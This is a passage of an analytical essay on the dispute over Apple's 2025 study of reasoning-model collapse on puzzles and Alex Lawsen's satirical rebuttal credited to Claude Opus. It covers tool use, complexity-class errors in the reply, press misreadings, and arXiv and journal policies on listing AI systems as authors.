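Chan also asks why anyone should judge the language model by itself when even ordinary chatbots can run code. Khan and colleagues gave a Python interpreter to o4-mini and to GPT-4o, a standard model without long reasoning, and both solved River Crossing puzzles with up to five pairs and a three-seat boat. The models usually wrote a breadth-first search, a program that tries every legal crossing from every position it has reached until it finds the goal.

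The two models' results differed at 20 pairs and four seats. GPT-4o rejected a full search as too slow, made up a plausible rule instead, and ran it without detecting that the result broke the puzzle's constraints. o4-mini also began with a faulty plan, but it simulated the plan in Python, found the error, and switched to a method that keeps the pairs together, which produced a correct final list.

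The team's evidence is three published ChatGPT conversations, so it can't show how often either model would succeed. The puzzle, with 20 pairs and a four-seat boat, is also the easy kind again, with a solution in 37 crossings. Even so, the o4-mini conversation is more interesting than the Lua test. The model had to test a plan, find it was wrong and replace it, which is much closer to what most people mean by reasoning than reproducing a textbook program. GPT-4o had the same interpreter and failed, so the interpreter alone can't explain o4-mini's success.

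*Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) discusses Apple's finding that standard models beat reasoning models on some puzzles. It likewise presents tools as a way to overcome the limitations of reasoning models.

None of this answers Apple's experiment with the pseudocode in the prompt. Shojaee and colleagues had expected that following a given algorithm would take much less computation than devising one. They conclude from the result that the weakness lies partly in executing and checking steps, not only in finding a strategy. A Python interpreter takes over that part of the job, so success with one is compatible with Apple's narrower claim that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures when working in text alone. Such success does count against reading the collapse as a limit on what an AI system can solve.

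### Solution length and difficulty

The reply's last argument is that the number of moves in a solution is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is. In Tower of Hanoi, anyone who knows the method can work out each move almost at once, however many moves there are. A puzzle with a much shorter solution may require searching through many possibilities. Lawsen uses this to explain why a model can make over 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi and still fail on puzzles that take fewer moves.

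The general point is sound, and the rerun with Gemini illustrates it well: the 197-crossing solution for 100 pairs was easier than the much shorter one for five. But the reply's first version supported the point with a table with errors in complexity theory, which labeled River Crossing NP-hard and Blocks World PSPACE. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and NP-hard problems are at least as hard as everything in that class. PSPACE is a broader class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

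Chan objected to both labels. A computer can quickly check a Blocks World solution, as Apple's simulator does, so placing the puzzle among the hardest problems in PSPACE makes no sense. River Crossing is NP-hard in a generalized form with arbitrary rules about who can be left with whom, but he doubted that this holds for actors and agents. He was right to doubt it, because one routine solves every size with four seats, and smaller boats allow only a handful of solvable sizes. (Khan and colleagues, writing without any joke in mind, call River Crossing "PSPACE-complete", which is a bigger mistake.)

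The second version drops River Crossing from the table and corrects the entry for Blocks World. A computer can find a nearly shortest solution to a Blocks World puzzle in time proportional to the number of blocks, but finding the shortest is NP-hard.

Apple's researchers had already reported that solution length doesn't predict failure from one puzzle to another. In the revised paper they reject the explanation that River Crossing involves more search, arguing that it involves less at the sizes where the models began to fail. The number of possible arrangements supports them, since three pairs and a boat can be arranged in at most 128 ways, legal or not, while eight Tower of Hanoi disks can be arranged in 6,561. But this comparison matters only for a solver who doesn't know the method for Tower of Hanoi, because one who does doesn't search at all. Shojaee and colleagues point instead to what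 the models saw in training, and Chan's trial with the puzzle's older names supports that explanation.

Only the second version makes a further complaint, which follows from the corrected entry for Blocks World. Apple's prompt asked for the "minimum sequence of moves", but the simulator accepted any valid sequence. Lawsen argues that a model following the instructions would have spent effort on the NP-hard task of finding the shortest solution, when the easier task of finding any valid solution would have earned full marks. The criticism is fair, but it is harder to judge how much the wording affected the scores, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases and Apple used one regular pattern of blocks at each size.

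Apple's Checker Jumping prompt also asked for the minimum number of moves, which Lawsen doesn't mention, but this makes no difference because every valid solution has the same length. Checkers can't move backward, and each red checker has to pass each blue one by a single jump, so every solution has N² jumps and 2N slides.

The revised Apple paper prints the Blocks World prompt without the word "minimum", and it still reports complete collapse from 30 blocks up.

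## The joke, its readers and the AI listed as author

Within a week of the first version, Lawsen had corrected the reply's token formula and its complexity table, even though he was by then calling the paper a joke.

### What Lawsen intended

Lawsen gave his account in a Substack essay, *When Your Joke Paper Goes Viral*, which both The Decoder and Kellogg quote. According to The Decoder, he had Claude Opus 4 write the response to Apple and never meant it as a genuine rebuttal. Kellogg quotes him calling it "obvious satire". The Decoder quotes him describing the attention as his "first real taste of something I'd made going properly viral" and as "kind of scary".

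Lawsen wrote that he realized he had "messed up" when a researcher in the field told him that they regularly had to review conference submissions of about the same quality as his satire. He concluded that it was "indistinguishable from what many people are aiming to pass off as legit".

The title, the first author and the acknowledgments all hint that the paper is a joke. The acknowledgments thank o3 and Gemini 2.5 for helpful comments, though both were among the models tested for the reply, and also thank everyone who spotted mismatched parentheses in an earlier draft. But the rest looks like any short technical comment, with an abstract, numbered equations and an apologetic footnote about the small sample. It ends with sensible advice, such as checking that a puzzle has a solution before scoring models on it. A reader who didn't know that Claude Opus was a language model was unlikely to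 get the joke.

The reply could be a joke and still make correct arguments. For example, six pairs can't cross the river in a boat that holds three. Not all of its errors were part of the joke, either. The wrong token formula came from a human who read the draft, and Lawsen's footnote treats it as an ordinary mistake. The second version corrects the paper and still defends its conclusion, so by 16 June Lawsen apparently held both that he had written the reply as satire and that its main complaint about Apple's tests was right. People who cited his essay as a retraction had missed the second point.

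### Errors a careful reader could catch

Several slips were visible to anyone who read the first version closely, without running a model or knowing much about Apple's experiments:

- The reference for Apple's paper gives the arXiv number of a different paper, the one that introduced DeepSeek-R1. An arXiv number begins with the year and month of posting, and this one begins with January 2025, five months before Apple's study appeared. The second version still has the wrong number.
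- The formula for the largest solvable puzzle rounds down to a whole number, yet the answer printed for two of the models is "7–8". Rounding down can't produce a range.
- The argument about accumulating errors supposes that someone grades the answer character by character, then uses a probability per token. A token often covers several characters, and Apple's simulator checked whole moves anyway.
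- The reply mentions models failing on "5-move River Crossing problems". The puzzle that takes five crossings is the one with two pairs, which Apple's prompt gave already solved.

A commenter on the forum Hacker News noticed the first of these in June 2025 and suspected that someone had "hallucinated" the reference. That is a reasonable guess, since language models often attach real-looking numbers to the wrong papers, but people also paste the wrong link. Another commenter checked Apple's charts and found the more serious problems. The models had used at most about 20,000 of their 64,000 tokens when their performance began to decline, and River Crossing scores fell before the puzzles became unsolvable.

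A third commenter parodied the reply's Lua experiment, writing that most seventh graders can't derive the Pythagorean theorem but can find it if given Google, "demonstrating intact reasoning capabilities". So within days, readers were scrutinizing the reply in places where they were inclined to argue with it.

### How the press read it

News outlets mostly took the reply at face value. On 13 June, 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple’s LLM ‘reasoning collapse’ study* (2025) called it a "detailed rebuttal" and mentioned in one sentence that it credited Claude Opus as co-author. The article also altered the reply's evidence. In the reply, a model stops listing moves to avoid making the answer too long, but in 9to5Mac's version it stops "to save tokens". The original output doesn't mention tokens, so the change made the output seem to support the claim about token limits much more strongly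 than it did.

VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* treated the AI co-author as part of the news, describing the reply as "importantly, co-authored by a reasoning LLM itself". The writer said the staff were not machine learning researchers and wouldn't declare Apple wrong. But the article reported that asking for a program "eliminated the collapse entirely", left out the reply's footnote about having too few trials, and drew lessons for companies buying AI systems. 9to5Mac, by contrast, had called the new tests preliminary.

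Writers also described Lawsen differently. 9to5Mac called him a researcher at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organization, while VentureBeat called him an independent researcher and technical writer. Kellogg called him a non-researcher. Fudzilla's *Apple’s AI paper gets push-back from other boffins* (2025), published on 16 June, the day of the second version, called him "a top boffin".

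### "C. Opus, Anthropic"

Other outlets credited the paper to Anthropic, which had not written it. The first version listed its authors as C. Opus of Anthropic and A. Lawsen of Open Philanthropy. Scientific papers normally list people and their employers this way, so anyone who read the byline as usual would conclude that an Anthropic researcher named Opus had led the work. Apple had also tested an Anthropic model and reported that it failed, which gave Anthropic a motive to reply and made the mistake easy to believe.

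The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, in *Research* (2025), realised on 13 June that "C. Opus" might be the model. The telecoms news site RCR Wireless missed this, and its article, *Anthropic fires back*, originally named Anthropic as lead author. The headline now has an asterisk, and a note at the top explains the printed affiliation and reports that Lawsen has since described the exercise as a joke. The note adds, fairly, that this "changes the narrative" but not the arguments.

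The revised article still says that Apple tested Claude Opus, when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also describes the impossible puzzle as getting six people across in a boat for three. Six people make only three pairs, and it is easy to check on paper that they can cross. The newsletter AI Central made the same error in *The Anthropic Rebuttal*. The reply's own wording, "N ≥ 6 actors/agents", encourages this misreading.

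AI Central credited every argument to Anthropic. Its writer remarked that it would be even more impressive if "Claude 4 Opera" had written the response on Anthropic's behalf. The model, which is actually called Claude Opus, had more or less written the response, but Anthropic was not involved.

### After the joke was out

Marcus called the reply a "Sokal-hoax style joke" in *Five quick updates*. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal got a nonsensical article published in a cultural studies journal, then revealed the hoax. Both papers appealed to opinions their readers already held, and Marcus complained that people who disliked Apple's conclusions kept sharing the reply as real after Lawsen had explained himself. But Sokal wrote nonsense on purpose to fool the editors, while Lawsen says he expected readers to see the joke. Lawsen also didn't have to get past referees, because arXiv doesn't peer-review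 papers.

Marcus also linked to a list of the reply's mathematical errors and to a technical critique by a computational linguist, @msukhareva, who called the reply "weak at best". These and his earlier essay on the token argument are reasons to doubt the reply. Lawsen's joking is not, although Marcus's subtitle makes it sound like the decisive point by saying that the most popular rebuttal was literally a joke.

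By 21 June a third paper had appeared, "The Illusion of the Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", credited to Dantas and "G. Pro", presumably Google's Gemini Pro. Economist Writing Every Day reprinted the abstract in *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* and asked in earnest whether "Pro and Dantas" believe that language models can reason. The abstract calls the reply "compelling" and agrees that flaws in Apple's tests produced the collapse. But it adds that asking for a program tests a different ability, and that the models may have a real weakness in carrying out long procedures step by step. Whether or not the paper is a joke, it interprets the evidence better than the reply does, and later studies of long execution found something similar.

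*Noosemia* (2025), an August academic paper on why people attribute intentions to AI systems, also cites the reply as a "direct rebuttal" of Apple and says that an AI first author would have been unthinkable a few years earlier. It doesn't mention the satire in that discussion, although Lawsen's essay had appeared two months before.

The longest-lasting confusion on record came in November 2025, when the Austin ML Journal Club, a machine learning reading group, discussed Apple's study and treated the reply as the work of Anthropic researchers. Hongsup Shin published the group's write-up on 20 November. Six days later, after a colleague at Anthropic alerted him, he added a correction in which he apologized for not checking the source and linked to Lawsen's essay. He left the original discussion in place and argued that the satire had worked because it raised concerns that many researchers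 share.

Shin's group assessed the reply sensibly. They accepted the distinction between a model that can't solve a puzzle and one that stops writing, but noted that it doesn't explain why models failed even when given the method. However, they also wrote that the models struggled partly because River Crossing is NP-hard. That claim was in the reply's first version, and Lawsen removed it in June. The group may have taken it from there and kept it even after the correction about who wrote the paper.

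### Why arXiv doesn't list AI authors

The second version lists Lawsen alone. It adds a statement of who did what and explains that arXiv's policy required him to remove Claude's name. This is more informative than the original byline, which listed "C. Opus" first and so implied that the model had done most of the work, without showing which parts. The Decoder says in one sentence that Claude wrote the response and in another that it wrote part of it.

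The policy was more than two years old by then. Research and Innovation Portsmouth's *ChatGPT continues to make headlines* (2023) reproduced it in February 2023, as did UKSG, a network of librarians and publishers. Under the policy, authors must report any significant use of AI text generators, as they would report other software or instruments. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all of it, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". The policy also says that nobody should list an AI tool as an author.

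The second part is the reason for the third. If a paper turns out to contain plagiarism or false references, someone has to answer for it, and a language model can't. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance most publishers follow, takes the same view. The committee adds, in a passage quoted in Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), that an AI tool has no legal standing, so it can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. The point about conflicts applies to the reply, because Anthropic made both its first author and one of the models under test. A human first author employed by Anthropic would have had to disclose that connection.

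Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, extends the argument to systems that carry out research on their own. Pennock argues that these systems still don't qualify as authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible, and that the scientists who use them have to supervise them, disclose what the systems contributed and answer questions about the result.

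In May 2026 arXiv added a penalty to its rule. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. According to the statement, which FlowingData (2026) reprinted, readers can't trust anything in such a paper. After the ban, according to The Decoder, an author's new submissions must first pass peer review. Some researchers worried that arXiv would enforce the rule selectively, or that people would add a rival's name to a bad paper.

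Hallucinated references are one of Dietterich's examples of such evidence. The reply's reference to Apple's paper would be a borderline case, because the paper exists and only its number is wrong. People also make that kind of error when copying.

### The case for naming the AI

The opposing argument is that a byline records who did the work, so leaving out whoever wrote the text makes the record false. Computational Complexity, a blog on theoretical computer science, illustrates the difficulty with a thought experiment. A professor and a student put equal effort into writing a paper by email, and the professor then discovers that the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and sending back the answers. The student should be removed as an author, but it would feel strange for the professor to publish the paper alone.

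The responsibility argument is also less clear-cut than arXiv's rule suggests. The same blog post mentions the ATLAS Collaboration, whose paper on the Higgs boson lists nearly three thousand authors, hardly any of whom could vouch for all of it. Scientists already use bylines for credit as well as for responsibility, and they accept that the responsibility is partly fictional.

But an AI's name in the byline can distort credit too. Anthropic said in 2026 that its AI had made a biological discovery on its own. A scientist at the University of Copenhagen then told reporters that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched the team's work (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Whether or not Claude drew on that work, naming the model as discoverer leaves out anyone whose ideas reached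 it through its training data or its users.

Disclosure avoids much of this trouble. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should require detailed accounts of how authors used AI, and he opens with his own. He used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for examples and legal precedents, to recall words from their definitions and to help with the bibliography, and wrote all the text himself. Readers can tell from this account which parts to check. They couldn't tell that from the reply's first byline, and many didn't realize that it referred to an AI.

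### Authorship by 2026

AI developers have begun to seriously credit AI as an author, which Lawsen did as a joke. In February 2026, four theoretical physicists posted a paper with a fifth author, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, whom they included "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett report in *What does generative AI mean for science?* that people hailed it as the first paper to list an AI tool as an author, though the reply had done so eight months earlier. A human stand-in can at least answer questions, but it is odd to ask a company's product manager to vouch for physics that other people did with the product.

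In May, OpenAI published its solution to a well-known geometry problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with "OpenAI" as the only author. OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck defended this, saying that the whole company had contributed, not only the people who prompted the model and checked the proof. The blog Computational Complexity agreed in this case, but argued that a published version should list everyone who worked on the model and name someone to handle the legal questions. A commenter under the post called the missing names marketing ahead of a stock market listing. Another pointed out that Anthropic had just announced its own solution, with "Claude" as an author.

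Many mathematicians want to keep the older convention. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, dated 2 June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, lists as one of the values of mathematics that results belong to "specific authors", who take credit for them and responsibility for their correctness. It also warns that AI models often fail to cite the human work they draw on.

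Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want mathematicians to give up an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records, and to judge one another more by talks, discussion and oral examination. A byline would matter less if nobody's job depended on it, but university hiring is still far from that.

A more modest rule from Computational Complexity covers Lawsen's case. While a company keeps a model to itself, the people who built it have a claim to authorship of what it produces. Once the company releases the model, it becomes a tool, and whoever uses it is the author and should disclose what it did. Claude Opus 4 was already publicly available in June 2025, so by this rule Lawsen should have signed the reply alone and explained Claude's part in it, as he did in the second version.
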